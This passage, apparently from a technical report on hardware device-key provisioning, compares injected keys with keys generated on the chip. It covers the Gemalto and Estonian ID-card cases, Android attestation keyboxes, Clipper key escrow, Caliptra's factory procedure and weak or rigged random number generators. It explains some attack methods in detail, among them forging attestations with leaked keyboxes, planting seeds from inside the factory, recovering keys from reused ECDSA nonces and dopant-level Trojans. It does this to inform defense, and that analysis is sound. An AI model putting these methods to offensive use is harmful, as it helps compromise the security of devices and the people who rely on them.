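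Gemalto denied the violation and later repeated, in a statement on the wider dispute with the police, that it had not breached its obligations. The police told a court that it had, and demanded €152 million. ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* quotes the police deputy director, Krista Aas, as saying that such a breach required the company's "knowledge and deliberate action". That article gives the number of affected cards as more than 700,000, but ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* gives more than 74,000, in line with the other accounts. The case ended in 2021 with a settlement of €2.2 million, according to University of Tartu's *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2022), or about 1.4% of the claim.

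Estonia had a contract, a chip that could generate keys, and equipment in its own offices, yet a police audit found that the agency did not know where the keys came from. The renewal system did not use the chip's key generation function. Estonia discovered this only because it published its citizens' certificates and the manufacturer's system had reused some keys. If every key had been different, an outsider would have had only the statistical pattern as evidence.

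### Android attestation keys

Android has required phones to support attestation since version 8.0. Apps can use it to check that a key is in secure hardware and that the phone's software is in an approved state. At first, phone makers installed the private attestation keys in the factory. Google's compatibility rules called for large groups of phones to share a key, for example 100,000 phones of one model, so that apps could not use the key to track a particular phone. One leaked key could therefore make attestations from the whole group untrustworthy.

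Leaked keys circulate as "keyboxes", files that contain attestation keys and their certificates. Guardsquare (2026), a company that sells app protection, describes how people use them to forge attestation results. Once a keybox becomes public, its serial numbers can end up on revocation lists, and attackers switch to one that hasn't been revoked. Google publishes the revoked serial numbers, and Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells services to check every certificate against them. Because publishing a keybox can get it revoked, some developers have started working on methods that do not expose the file.

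The source of a leaked keybox is often unclear. A phone maker or supplier may have lost it, or somebody may have extracted the key from a phone with a security flaw. Only a leak from a maker or supplier is evidence against injection in particular, since a security flaw could also expose a key that the phone had generated itself.

Google decided to remove the private keys from the factory and switch to a new scheme, remote key provisioning. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) says the change was meant to prevent leaks in the supply chain and let phones recover after a compromise. Under the old scheme, Google had to revoke a leaked key, which could cut off the owners of genuine phones from services that relied on that key.

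1. Each phone generates a permanent key pair in its secure environment. The private key stays there.
2. The phone maker reads out the public key in the factory and uploads it to Google.
3. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, it generates attestation keys and sends a CSR for them, which it signs with its permanent private key.
4. Google's servers check that signature against the uploaded public key and return certificates for the attestation keys.
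5. The phone repeats the request when its certificates expire, generally after at most two months, or when it runs out of keys.

Bires says that Google separates its servers so that the server that recognizes a phone does not see its attestation keys. Each app also gets a different key. Phones therefore no longer need to share keys to protect privacy. An extracted attestation key soon expires. Theft of a phone's permanent key would be more serious, because the thief could request new certificates until Google noticed and blocked that key.

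The factory still has to upload the right public keys, and a dishonest employee could add one for a phone that does not exist. The Android Open Source Project plans to have the processor manufacturer also collect or certify the public keys in its own facilities, so that Google does not have to rely on the phone maker alone.

Remote provisioning was optional in Android 12, and Google announced that it would be mandatory from Android 13. The change is still incomplete because old phones remain in use. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* reports that Google introduced a new root certificate in February 2026, and that phones with remote provisioning have used only the new root since April 10. Older phones with factory keys that cannot change will stay on the old root indefinitely, so services must continue to accept both roots to keep customers with those phones.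 A service could now refuse the old root to block forgeries that use leaked factory keys, but it would lose those customers.

### The Clipper chip and split keys

The Clipper chip used injected keys so that copies could be kept. The US government announced it in April 1993 as a chip for encrypting telephone calls that investigators could still decrypt with legal authorization. Each chip had a permanent 80-bit secret called the unit key. During a call, the chip encrypted the call's temporary key with its unit key and sent the result along with the conversation. An investigator who had the unit key could recover the temporary key and listen.

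To make abuse harder, the government split each unit key *U* between two escrow agents, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an office of the Treasury Department:

*U* = *U*₁ ⊕ *U*₂

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the two parts bit by bit and writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Both parts are 80 bits long. If the government had cut the key in half, each agent would have needed to guess only the other 40 bits, which have about a trillion possible values. With this method, an agent with one part still has to guess among all 2⁸⁰ possible keys.

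The computer scientist Dorothy Denning described the planned factory procedure in 1993. A representative of each escrow agent would enter a secret random seed into a laptop in a vault at the manufacturer. The laptop would use the two seeds and the chips' serial numbers to compute both parts of each key, then write the parts to separate disks, one for each agent. A third disk would hold the complete keys for programming the chips. The staff would then erase everything in the vault and might destroy the laptop.

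Splitting protects the stored copies well against a thief or a corrupt official at one agency. It doesn't protect them if both agents cooperate, and both belonged to the same government's executive branch. It also doesn't protect the keys while they are in the vault, because the laptop and the third disk contain them whole. Anyone who recorded both seeds there could recompute the keys later. And once investigators have combined the parts for one wiretap, the resulting key decrypts every other call from that chip, past or future, unless their equipment reliably deletes it.

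A provisioner that splits its archive of device keys between two sites gets the same protection, with the same gaps. Splitting works better when nobody ever has to put the parts together. In Estonia's Smart-ID service, according to the University of Tartu, the phone holds one share of the key and a server holds the other, and every signature requires both. But a server chip that must sign during startup, perhaps without a network connection, cannot easily depend on a second machine.

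### How far the cases count against injection

The table compares who needed each secret with who had it.

| Secret | Who needed it, apart from the device | Who else had it |
|---|---|---|
| SIM card key | The mobile operator | The card's manufacturer, at least until delivery, and anyone who intercepted the file |
| SecurID seed | The customer's login system | RSA, and the intruders for any seeds they took |
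| Estonian card key from outside the chip | Nobody | The system that generated it |
| Android factory key | Nobody | Whoever generated or installed it, and anyone who got a leaked keybox |
| Clipper unit key | Investigators, but not the callers | The two escrow agents, each with one part |

The first two cases show that attackers target stores of keys and will attack a supplier to reach its customers. On-chip generation would not necessarily have prevented these thefts, because SIM keys and SecurID seeds are symmetric, so the party that checks the secret must also hold it. Even if a SIM card generated its own key, the operator would still need a copy. With a device private key, the verifier needs only the public key. A provisioner that injects private keys therefore creates an avoidable risk, but it can delete its copy without breaking anything, which a mobile operator cannot do.

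The Estonian case is the best evidence on whether provisioners can be relied on to delete keys, although it concerned a promise never to have them. The renewal system wrote the same key into two cards, so it must still have had the key after writing the first. Nobody outside the manufacturer noticed for years, and a promise to delete keys could be broken in the same way.

Defenders of injection can argue that a well-run HSM site, with encrypted transfers, prompt deletion and no outside connection, leaves much less to steal. Gemalto's account partly supports this, because the attackers apparently found it easier to intercept files than to enter the production network. Outsiders can also inspect such a site. In Android's system, a phone maker may sign its phones' public keys itself instead of uploading them, but according to the documentation of Fuchsia, another Google operating system, the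 maker must first pass an audit of its factory security, CA, HSM configuration and incident response plans.

This defense is reasonable for a site that works that way, and none of these cases shows an attacker taking keys from inside an HSM. But an audit covers only the places the auditor knows about. The SIM files were exposed on their way to customers, and the Estonian keys came from a renewal service that the police thought was generating them on the chip. RSA had put its seeds on a well-protected server, and it would have lost far less if it hadn't kept them.

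## Keys generated inside the chip during test

With on-chip generation, the factory receives only public keys, so it has no store of private keys for an intruder to copy. The Estonian identity cards contained chips that could generate their own keys, but the renewal system didn't use that feature. Whether a claim of on-chip generation is true therefore depends on which circuit generates the random bits, where the bits go next, and what the tester can access in the meantime.

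Caliptra is a useful example because its developers publish the circuit design, the boot code and the factory procedure. It takes up about a quarter of a square millimeter inside a larger chip. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips, according to version 2.0 of the main specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). The company that builds Caliptra into its chip, called the integrator, makes several choices that affect who can learn the key.

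### From random bits to a certificate

Caliptra has its own small processor, which starts by running the boot ROM, a program in read-only memory that nobody can change once the chip is made. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification covers the steps inside the chip, and the provisioning guide covers the rest. The procedure below applies when the chip generates its own secret.

1. The tester moves the chip into the manufacturing state, sets a request bit through the chip's test port, and restarts it.
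2. The boot ROM confirms that the chip is in the manufacturing state and reads 512 bits (64 bytes) from the TRNG. These bits are the UDS seed.
3. The boot ROM passes the seed to the fuse controller, the circuit that writes the fuses, in pieces of 32 or 64 bits.
4. The boot ROM has the fuse controller add a checksum, which locks the seed against further writes. It then reports success or failure to the tester.
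5. The chip restarts. Its hardware turns the seed into the UDS, and the boot ROM derives two identity key pairs from it.
6. If the tester has asked for a CSR, the boot ROM prepares one for each public key and signs it with the matching private key. It leaves both in a mailbox, a shared memory that the tester can read.
7. The tester forwards the CSRs to the HSM, receives the certificates and moves the chip into production.

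The tester sends requests and reads status bits, public keys and signatures. It never receives the seed.

The random bits in step 2 come from a physical noise source, which can fail, so the hardware tests the bits first. One test fails if a noise wire produces the same bit 41 times in a row. From any given starting point, a perfect source would do this about once in 2⁴⁰ (a trillion) tries. Another test counts the ones in each window of bits and, by default, fails if the count is below 512 or above 1,536. A window appears to consist of 512 readings from four wires, or 2,048 bits, so the limits would be a quarter and three quarters of the bits. By default, two failures trigger an alert. These tests catch a source that is stuck or heavily biased, but not one rigged to produce output that looks random.

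The bits then go through conditioning, a cryptographic mixing step that removes remaining bias. Engineers can bypass conditioning to measure the raw noise, and a factory would need to make sure the bypass is off before the chip draws its seed.

In simplified form, the derivation in step 5 is

UDS = decrypt(*K*, seed)
*C* = derive(UDS, "idevid_cdi")
P-384 key pair = generate(derive(*C*, "idevid_ecc_key"))
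ML-DSA-87 key pair = generate(derive(*C*, "idevid_mldsa_key"))

P-384 is an elliptic curve, and ML-DSA-87 is a newer signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The labels are public. *K* is the obfuscation key, which a whole class of chips shares. Somebody who reads the seed from the fuses still needs *K* to compute the private keys. CHIPS Alliance describes *K* as known only to the Caliptra hardware, but the port list for its subsystem design shows *K* as a 256-bit input from outside the block. Because the integrator has to supply that input, the integrator presumably has a copy or could make one.

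The derived secrets go into a key vault, a memory whose contents the processor can use but not read. The boot ROM erases the UDS once it has computed *C*. It erases the identity private keys after using them to sign certificates for the next pair of keys, which can also incorporate a secret from the chip's owner. The identity private keys therefore exist for only part of each startup, before the chip loads any updatable firmware.

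The two certificates differ greatly in size. A P-384 signature takes 96 bytes, while an ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, about 72 times the size of the seed. CHIPS Alliance recommends that the chip store only the signature and rebuild the rest of the certificate from a template when needed. The whole CSR message is about 8 KB, including its 64-byte authentication code.

The identity keys and their certificates cannot be renewed, and the certificates are valid until December 31, 9999. A seed that leaks in the factory is therefore a problem for the life of the chip.

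### Who supplies the seed

The integrator can choose whether the chip generates the seed. Caliptra 2 has two modes. In passive mode, Caliptra measures the chip's firmware and signs reports, while the integrator's own circuits manage startup and the fuses. In subsystem mode, Caliptra comes with a fuse controller and a life-cycle controller, and it manages secure startup for the whole chip.

| Configuration | Source of the seed |
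|---|---|
| Passive mode, as in Caliptra 1 | The integrator's own programming procedure |
| Subsystem mode, internal source | Caliptra's TRNG |
| Subsystem mode, external source | An HSM, or another method that the integrator chooses |
| Subsystem mode, combined source | Caliptra's TRNG together with a value from the factory |

The combined source appears in an early draft of version 2.1 of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* main specification, but not in version 2.0. The draft gives the seed length as 384 bits in one place and 512 in another. The fuse layout and the boot ROM both use 512, so 384 is probably a leftover.

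In passive mode, the integrator could still generate the seed on the chip with another random number generator. But Caliptra doesn't provide the procedure for this, and its open boot code doesn't show where the seed came from.

The documents also disagree on the external source. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025), only Caliptra's core can write the seed to the fuses. The main specification allows a seed generated by an HSM to be pushed into the fuse controller. An external seed might have to go through the core, but the boot ROM procedure takes its 512 bits only from the TRNG. The hardware rule suggests that the internal source is the normal choice for subsystem mode, but it doesn't show that every integrator uses it. A buyer who learns that a chip contains Caliptra still has to ask which mode and source its maker chose.

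Another possible source is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that recomputes the secret from tiny manufacturing differences in the chip each time the chip starts, so the fuses don't have to store it.

### What each life-cycle state permits

The main protection during test is the order of events. Caliptra's life-cycle controller, like OpenTitan's, moves only forward through its states. Most state changes during manufacturing require a token, which works like a password. The current state determines how much the tester can reach through the test port and whether it can use scan circuits, which can shift out the contents of the chip's registers.

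The table follows CHIPS Alliance's list of access rights. "Optional" means that the integrator decides.

| State | Purpose | Access through the test port | Scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Blank chip | Life-cycle controller only | No |
| Test unlocked | Testing, writing tokens | Life-cycle controller and both processors; chip-level port optional | Yes |
| Test locked | Shipping between sites | Life-cycle controller only | No |
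| Manufacturing | Writing the seed, exporting the CSR | Life-cycle controller; chip-level port optional | No |
| Manufacturing, debug unlocked | Finding faults on the line | Life-cycle controller and both processors; chip-level port optional | Optional, outside Caliptra |
| Production | Normal use | Life-cycle controller only | No |
| Production, debug unlocked | Finding faults in finished chips | Life-cycle controller and both processors; chip-level port optional | Optional, outside Caliptra |
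| Return for repair | Fault analysis | Life-cycle controller and both processors; chip-level port optional | Yes |
| Scrap | Permanent retirement | Life-cycle controller only | No |

The second processor in the table, the manufacturer control unit, runs the integrator's firmware. Production end, a variant of the production state, allows the same access but permanently rules out a return for repair. The chip no longer works in the scrap state, and entering that state erases the secrets in the fuses.

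The tester has the most access in the test-unlocked state, when the chip has no seed yet. By the time the seed exists, scan is off and the tester can't directly reach either processor. If somebody asks to reopen debugging, the hardware wipes its working copies of the UDS and other secrets as soon as it detects the request, before it checks for the right token or signature. The fuses keep the seed, so the chip can recover its identity at a later start with debugging off.

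### How a key could still get out

The manufacturing state deserves the closest look because the chip creates its seed while the chip-level test port may be open. The integrator's wiring determines what the tester can do with that port. The seed also travels from Caliptra to the fuse controller over the chip's internal bus, which the integrator designs because every chip needs a different one. If the integrator attaches a debugging circuit that records bus traffic and leaves it active in this state, the tester could read the seed as it passes. The tester would still need the obfuscation key to compute the private keys. Caliptra's own circuits are published, but that doesn't help an outsider check for such a recorder, because it would be in the integrator's part of the chip.

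Factory firmware is a second possible route. Under the provisioning guide, the tester can load its own program into the manufacturer control unit to carry out test and programming steps. This program shares the bus with Caliptra and the fuse controller, so every request on the bus carries a label identifying its sender, which each block checks before answering. The control unit's hardware adds the label, so a malicious program can't label its requests as Caliptra's. CHIPS Alliance requires the integrator's bus to pass the labels on unchanged. If a design error altered them, a factory program might gain access that only Caliptra should have.

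The seed would leak most simply if software could read the fuses. In production, the hardware loads the secret fuses directly into Caliptra, and CHIPS Alliance requires that no firmware, including Caliptra's boot ROM, be able to read them. This production rule doesn't by itself settle whether a program could read the seed during the manufacturing state, between the first write and the lock. The boot ROM keeps this interval short by adding the checksum before it reports back to the tester. A careful integrator would still try to read the fuses during that interval on a sample chip, since a mistake there would affect every chip it makes.

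An insider could try to plant a seed instead of stealing one. The fuse controller makes this harder because it accepts a seed only in the manufacturing state and does not write to fuses that already contain data. If somebody had planted a seed beforehand, the boot ROM's write would fail and the tester would receive an error. But a dishonest operator could ignore the error and request the CSR anyway. The message format has no field that records how the chip got its seed, so the HSM could not distinguish this request from an ordinary one.

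The insider also seems able to plant a seed in the manufacturing state with debugging unlocked, because the tester can then reach Caliptra's processor, which has permission to write the seed. Wiping the secrets first doesn't prevent this, since the attack involves writing a secret rather than reading one. The factory token for this mode provides weaker protection than the signed challenge that a production chip requires. CHIPS Alliance justifies the simpler check on the grounds that this phase takes place in an authorized company's facility. That reasoning conflicts with Palmer's advice to assume a hostile manufacturing environment.

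An attacker who planted a seed in a chip would need the obfuscation key to compute the private keys, and CHIPS Alliance lists obfuscation as the defense against forged seeds. Without that key, the attacker could still give two chips the same identity by planting the same seed in both, but the CA would notice if it compared public keys.

Forgetting to write the seeds could have a similar effect, because every chip of that design would start from the same blank fuses and derive the same keys. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a set of rules for deriving device keys in layers, treats a missing UDS as all zeros so that the results are predictable. The factory must then check that each finished chip gives a different result.

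Testing and initialization at the test house are outside the scope of Caliptra's specifications, as are attacks that open the chip's package. The specifications do list questions for integrators to ask about anyone who supplies seeds, including whether that party could give several chips the same seed or use the obfuscation key to expose the UDS.

### The Open Compute recommendation and its cost

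Palmer recommends, but does not require, that each device generate its own UDS and identity key to avoid the exposure that comes with injection. A provisioner that injects both secrets can still comply if it reports doing so and meets the other rules. The recommendation is therefore useful to a buyer mainly because the buyer can ask to see that report.

One weakness of the recommended procedure is that a new device has no earlier identity it can use to answer a challenge, so the CA has to rely on the factory's secure channel to know that the public key came from a real chip. With injection, the provisioner made the secret, so it already knows the matching public key.

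On-chip generation also slows the line, although the chip itself adds little of the delay. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra starts and derives its keys in less than 200 milliseconds at 400 MHz. Replacing the 1 second allowed for making a key pair in the earlier timing example with two Caliptra starts of 0.2 seconds each, and placing an HSM beside the tester, gives a total of 21.9 seconds per chip. Injection with prepared keys takes 21 seconds, so the tester handles about 4% fewer chips per hour with on-chip generation. The other times in the example are invented, but the result suggests that the time needed to generate keys is a weak reason for injecting them into a large server chip.

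The greater burden is that a CA must be able to respond while the chip is on the production line. Google counts having no CA in the factory as one of the main benefits of preparing secrets in advance. In that method, the provisioner injects the UDS, and its systems must not keep a copy afterwards.

Google also describes a way to remove the CA from the production line without injecting the whole secret. The chip combines its own random bits with bits from the factory and exports its public key. The manufacturer keeps only a 64-byte hash of that public key, so a million chips need 64 MB of storage. When someone later wants to verify a chip, an online CA checks the public key against the manufacturer's list and issues a certificate. The CA doesn't ask for proof that the requester has the private key, which is safe because the certificate is useless without that key.

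With this method, the production line still has to wait for the chip, but an outage at the CA no longer stops production. The disadvantage is that a chip without a stored certificate can't later prove its identity to a verifier that is offline and hasn't saved a copy of the certificate. This probably matters less in a data center than in a device that rarely connects to a network.

### Who sees the key if the hardware works

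The table compares the two sources of the seed, assuming that the fuses, ports and bus work as specified and that the random numbers are good. Passive mode belongs in the right-hand column unless the integrator uses another generator on the chip.

| Party | Chip draws the seed | Seed comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator, which designs the chip | Has the obfuscation key but not the seed, so cannot compute the private keys | Can compute the private keys if it also has the seed |
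| Foundry | May be able to read the obfuscation key from the layout, but does not have the seed | Same, unless it obtains the seed |
| Test house | Sees public keys, CSRs and certificates | Also has the seed if it passes through the tester unencrypted, but needs the obfuscation key to use it |
| Provisioner | Sees public keys, CSRs and certificates | Has the seed, and can compute the private keys if it also has the obfuscation key, as it may if it is the integrator |
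| CA | Has only the public keys | Same, unless it also runs the HSM that made the seed |
| Board maker and buyer | Have only the chip | Same |

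## Weak or rigged random number generation inside the chip

A private key that has never left the chip is still not secret if an outsider can guess it. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try, but this protects the key only if the chip is about equally likely to choose any of them. If a faulty generator has only a million possible outputs, as in the earlier example of batch testing, an outsider who knows how it works can compute all million key pairs in advance. The outsider can then find a device's private key by looking up the public key from its certificate in this list.

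Debian, a version of Linux, had a flaw of this kind that became known in 2008. *Ensuring High-Quality Randomness in Cryptographic Key Generation* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Boneh and colleagues, 2013) explains that after a mistaken software change, almost the only thing that varied between keys was the process ID, a small number that Linux gives each running program. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) counts 294,912 possible keys for each key size.

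If Caliptra's seeds were guessable, an integrator with the obfuscation key could compute its customers' device keys without ever having received a seed.

### How many chips share a key

A generator has *k* bits of entropy if its output is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2ᵏ equally likely values. Among *N* chips there are about *N*²/2 pairs, and each pair has a chance of 1 in 2ᵏ of drawing the same secret. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore

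*N*²/2 × 1/2ᵏ = *N*²/2ᵏ⁺¹

The table applies this to a million chips. The last column assumes 1,000 processor cores that each compute 50,000 keys per second, an invented speed.

| Entropy | Expected matching pairs | Time to compute every possible key |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 477,000 | 0.02 seconds |
| 32 bits | 116 | 86 seconds |
| 40 bits | 0.45 | 6 hours |
| 48 bits | 0.002 | 65 days |
| 64 bits | 0.00000003 | 11,700 years |

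At 32 bits of entropy, a factory that compares its chips' public keys will almost certainly notice the problem. At 40 bits, there is a 63% chance that no two of a million chips share a key, yet an attacker can compute every possible key in an afternoon. At 48 bits, the factory has almost no chance of noticing. The attacker needs two months to compute the keys, but only has to do this once per chip design.

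If a comparison of keys from a million chips finds no matches, the generator is therefore unlikely to have 37 bits of entropy or fewer, but the result is little evidence of how much more it has. A device key should have at least 128 bits of entropy, and at that level a factory would need to compare about 26 quintillion chips to expect a single match.

A chip's own tests cannot reveal that its key matches another chip's. If a faulty generator picks one of 2³² starting values and hashes it to produce 512 bits, those bits pass every statistical test. Testing one sample chip a million times helps only if the starting value varies between restarts in the same way as it varies between chips.

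The formula also assumes that every output is equally likely. Real faults tend to favor certain outputs, which produces more matches and makes the favored keys easier to guess.

### Taiwan's smart cards

The closest real case to a faulty generator in a device chip is Taiwan's national identity card. The card generates its own RSA keys at a government registration office, and the issuing authority states that the private key cannot be exported. In March 2012, Bernstein, Chang and colleagues downloaded about three million certificates from the public directory for their paper *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (2013). The certificates contained more than two million 1,024-bit RSA keys, and the researchers computed the private keys for 184 of these from the public keys alone.

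They began by looking for shared primes. Anyone who can split the product in an RSA public key into its two primes can compute the private key. Suppose that two cards happen to use the same prime *p*:

*N*₁ = *p* × *q*₁
*N*₂ = *p* × *q*₂

Factoring a well-made *N*₁ alone is infeasible, but Euclid's algorithm takes microseconds to find the largest number that divides both *N*₁ and *N*₂. For 77 and 91, the difference is 14, dividing 77 by 14 leaves a remainder of 7, and 7 divides 14 exactly. The shared prime is therefore 7, and the keys are 7 × 11 and 7 × 13.

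This search broke 103 keys in 45 minutes on four processor cores. One prime appeared in 46 of them, and its binary form is two ones followed almost entirely by zeros. The generator had apparently supplied only zeros, and the card's software had set the top two bits to one and searched upward for the next prime.

Other primes consisted of a short repeated bit pattern, such as 001. The researchers listed the 164 primes that patterns of 1, 3, 5 or 7 bits would give and tried each one as a divisor, which broke 18 more keys. Patterns of 9 bits broke another 4. The researchers then used a mathematical method that can recover a prime from an approximate guess to find primes that only partly followed a pattern, which brought the total to 184 broken keys. Of these, 81 shared no prime with any other key, so a check for shared primes would have missed them.

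The chip offered health tests that should have caught such extreme failures, but the authority estimated that about 10,000 cards had gone out with the tests off. According to the team's website, *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, the authority blamed "human error". With the tests off, the cards also skipped the mixing step and made their keys from raw generator output. Mixing would have hidden the patterns, making the weak keys harder to exploit but also harder to recognize. This is a good reason to test the noise before mixing it, as Caliptra does.

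The fault was intermittent. Cardholders generally have two keys each, so those 10,000 cards held about 20,000 keys. If all 184 broken keys came from those cards, the researchers broke just under 1% of the keys, and a random sample of 100 would have had about a 40% chance of containing none of the broken ones.

Elliptic-curve keys have no prime factors that two keys could share, so a simple comparison of public keys finds only identical keys. This makes a weak generator harder to detect from a collection of elliptic-curve keys than from a collection of RSA keys, although an attacker who knows the fault can exploit it with either type of key.

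### Network devices and other failures outside the noise source

In *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues searched for weak keys by scanning the public internet for servers that use TLS, which secures websites, or SSH, which secures remote logins. They collected 5.8 million distinct certificates from 12.8 million TLS hosts and 6.2 million distinct keys from 10.2 million SSH hosts.

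Comparing their roughly 11 million distinct RSA keys pair by pair would have taken 30 years, so they multiplied all the keys together and used the product to find any factor each key shared with the others. A rented 16-core computer did this in 1.3 hours for about $5. This gave them the private keys for 64,081 TLS hosts, or 0.5% of the total. Nearly all the vulnerable machines they could identify were devices such as routers, firewalls and server management cards.

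A group of 576 IBM management cards all used primes from a list of only nine. Nine primes form 36 different pairs (9 × 8 / 2), so an average of 16 cards shared each key.

Heninger and colleagues reproduced a common form of the failure in the laboratory. Linux could hand out random numbers during startup before it had collected any unpredictable input, so two identical devices could start from the same state and choose the same first prime. The encryption software also mixed in the current time in seconds. If the clock ticked over at slightly different points in the two devices' searches for a second prime, they found different second primes and ended up with different public keys that shared the first prime.

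This was a software fault, so it is weak evidence of a problem in chips with a dedicated noise circuit. But a chip on a tester resembles those routers in that it has just started for the first time, runs the same firmware as every other chip, and has to make a permanent key almost immediately. The noise circuit helps only if the firmware waits for its output. Heninger and colleagues advise device makers to generate many keys on the finished product under realistic conditions and look for repeats. They also suggest loading a truly random seed into each device at the factory. If the device had no other source of randomness, this would bring back some of the exposure that comes with injected keys.

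*Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era*, a later study, found that 1 in 172 of 75 million RSA keys from the internet shared a factor with another. In a sample of 100 million certificates from Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of website certificates, only 5 could be broken through a shared factor. The study attributes the gap overwhelmingly to internet-connected devices.

A weak generator can also expose a good key later, when the chip uses it. An elliptic-curve signature (ECDSA) requires a fresh random number *t* each time. For a message with hash *h*, the signature consists of *r*, which the signer computes from *t*, and

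*s* = (*h* + *dr*) / *t*

where *d* is the private key and the arithmetic is modulo *n*. If a chip uses the same *t* for two different messages, *r* is the same in both signatures, and anyone who sees them can compute

*t* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)
*d* = (*ts*₁ − *h*₁) / *r*

Heninger and colleagues used the equivalent flaw in the older DSA scheme to obtain the private keys of 105,728 SSH hosts. Injected keys are also at risk, because even a key generated perfectly in an HSM can be exposed if the chip's own generator repeats a number when signing. A chip can avoid these repeats by computing *t* from the message and a secret instead of generating it randomly.

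A good noise source doesn't help if the software uses its output badly. ROCA, the flaw that affected newer Estonian identity cards, was in how Infineon chips constructed their RSA primes. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting critical vulnerabilities in millions of security chips, electronic passports, laptops and login tokens, and notes that users of the flawed chips were worse off than people who had used a standard software library. Testing the noise source cannot catch this kind of fault, because the fault is in a later step.

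### Generators that somebody has rigged

An accidental fault leaves clues such as repeated patterns. Somebody who weakens a generator on purpose can avoid them. A dishonest designer could, for example, compute each chip's seed as

seed = *F*(*S*, serial number)

where *S* is a secret in the circuit and *F* is a strong encryption function. The seeds look random and all differ, but the designer can recompute every one. The drawback for the designer is that anyone who extracts *S* from one chip can do the same.

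The cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung gave the name kleptography to a more careful kind of sabotage, in which the device contains only the attacker's public key. Suppose that the designer keeps a private key *y* and builds the matching public key *Y* = *yG* into the chip. The chip draws its identity key *d*₁ honestly and exports the public key *d*₁*G*. It then computes its attestation key as

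*d*₂ = hash(*d*₁*Y*)

The designer multiplies the exported public key by *y*. Since *y*(*d*₁*G*) = *d*₁(*yG*) = *d*₁*Y*, the result is the same input to the hash, so the designer can compute *d*₂. A competitor who dissects the chip finds *Y* and can prove that the designer cheated, but can't compute anybody's key without *y* or *d*₁.

No test of the output can rule out either scheme, because reliably telling the output of *F* from random bits without knowing *S* would require breaking the encryption function. A passed test shows only that the bits look random to someone who doesn't know *S*.

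The foundry could also weaken a sound design. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) describes such an attack on a design derived from the generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. That generator produces each 128-bit output by encrypting a 128-bit value *c* with a 128-bit key *K*, both of which normally change unpredictably. The attack permanently fixes all of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c*, so each output has only 2ⁿ possible values. The encryption still makes the outputs look random. With *n* = 32, they passed every test in the randomness test suite published by NIST, the US standards institute.

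The sabotage changes the dopants, the impurities that determine how a piece of silicon conducts, so that some one-bit memory cells always output the same value. For *n* = 32, it alters 4 of the 32 transistors in each of 224 cells. It adds no wires or transistors, and microscope photographs of the wiring would match the original design. Becker and colleagues thought that special equipment might eventually identify the dopants, but considered this impractical for a large chip with millions of small transistors.

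Intel's design tests itself at every startup by feeding a known input through the circuit and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the output with the correct value. The attacker gets around this by simulating different fixed values for *K* and *c* until one combination produces the correct checksum by chance, which takes about two billion tries on average. Every sabotaged chip then passes the self-test, which still detects ordinary manufacturing defects. The chips also pass a separate test that monitors the noise source, because the sabotage leaves that source intact.

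At 32 bits, comparing a million chips could still reveal the sabotage. It could be harder to detect if the chip joined several outputs to make its secret, since each output might add as many as 32 more bits. An attacker who can choose *n* would aim for a total high enough to avoid matches but low enough to search, probably between 45 and 50 bits based on the table above.

This evidence shows only what a foundry could do. Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. On-chip generation still requires trusting the designer and the foundry not to weaken the random number generator, even if neither ever receives a key.

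### What standards and batch checks can catch

The Open Compute specification edited by Palmer requires random values, whether from the chip or an HSM, to follow NIST's recommendations for entropy sources and random bit generators. Bernstein and colleagues describe the usual good practice, which is to measure in advance how unpredictable the noise circuit is, test its signal while it runs, and hash the output. This practice would probably have prevented the failure in the Taiwanese cards.

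Certification only partly assures buyers that a product follows such practice. The Taiwanese chip and the card's software had both passed recognized security certifications. The card's certificate covered only the mode with the tests on, but issuers could still use the other mode. The research team found no evidence that the certifiers had assessed the quality of the generator's design. A buyer should therefore ask whether the chip is certified and which mode the factory uses.

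Blocking outside access to the generator protects its output but makes the generator harder to inspect. Intel left test ports out of its generator so that attackers couldn't use them, but Becker and colleagues point out that testers must then rely on the built-in self-test. A manufacturer could make inspection easier by giving independent laboratories sample chips with access to the raw noise and disabling that access in the chips it sells. Testing the samples would reveal a poor design, but not a change that the foundry made only to later batches.

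Comparing public keys across a batch takes little effort and is worth doing, provided that the factory responds correctly to a match. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues consider using a central database to make a device generate another key if its first is already taken. They reject this because it hides the weakness without fixing it. The device gets a unique key, but an attacker can still find it by replaying the same few starting states.

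Taiwan's authority at first made a similar mistake by revoking only the certificates with shared primes and replacing only those people's cards. Bernstein and colleagues argued that a repeated prime shows the whole generator is malfunctioning, so the authority should revoke every key from that generation of hardware. The authority later began tracing the rest of the batch through 408 registration offices. On a production line, the equivalent response to a single match is to stop the line and hold every chip with the same generator, including those whose keys look fine.

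### Adding randomness from outside the chip

A provisioner that doubts the chip's generator could send the chip random bits to mix into its key. But a faulty or rigged chip might ignore them, and the provisioner could not tell. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues solved this with a protocol in which the device proves, without revealing the key, that it used those bits. On a $70 home router, the protocol took 2.1 times as long as ordinary key generation for RSA keys and 4.4 times as long for elliptic-curve keys.

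True2F, a design for login tokens, has a faster version for elliptic-curve keys. The outsider there is the user's web browser, but an HSM beside the tester could play the same part:

1. The HSM picks a random number *v* and a second random number *z*. It sends the chip only the hash *c* = *H*(*v*, *z*), which commits it to *v* without revealing it.
2. The chip picks its own random number *w* and sends back the point *wG*.
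3. The HSM reveals *v* and *z*. It computes the chip's public key itself, as *wG* + *vG*.
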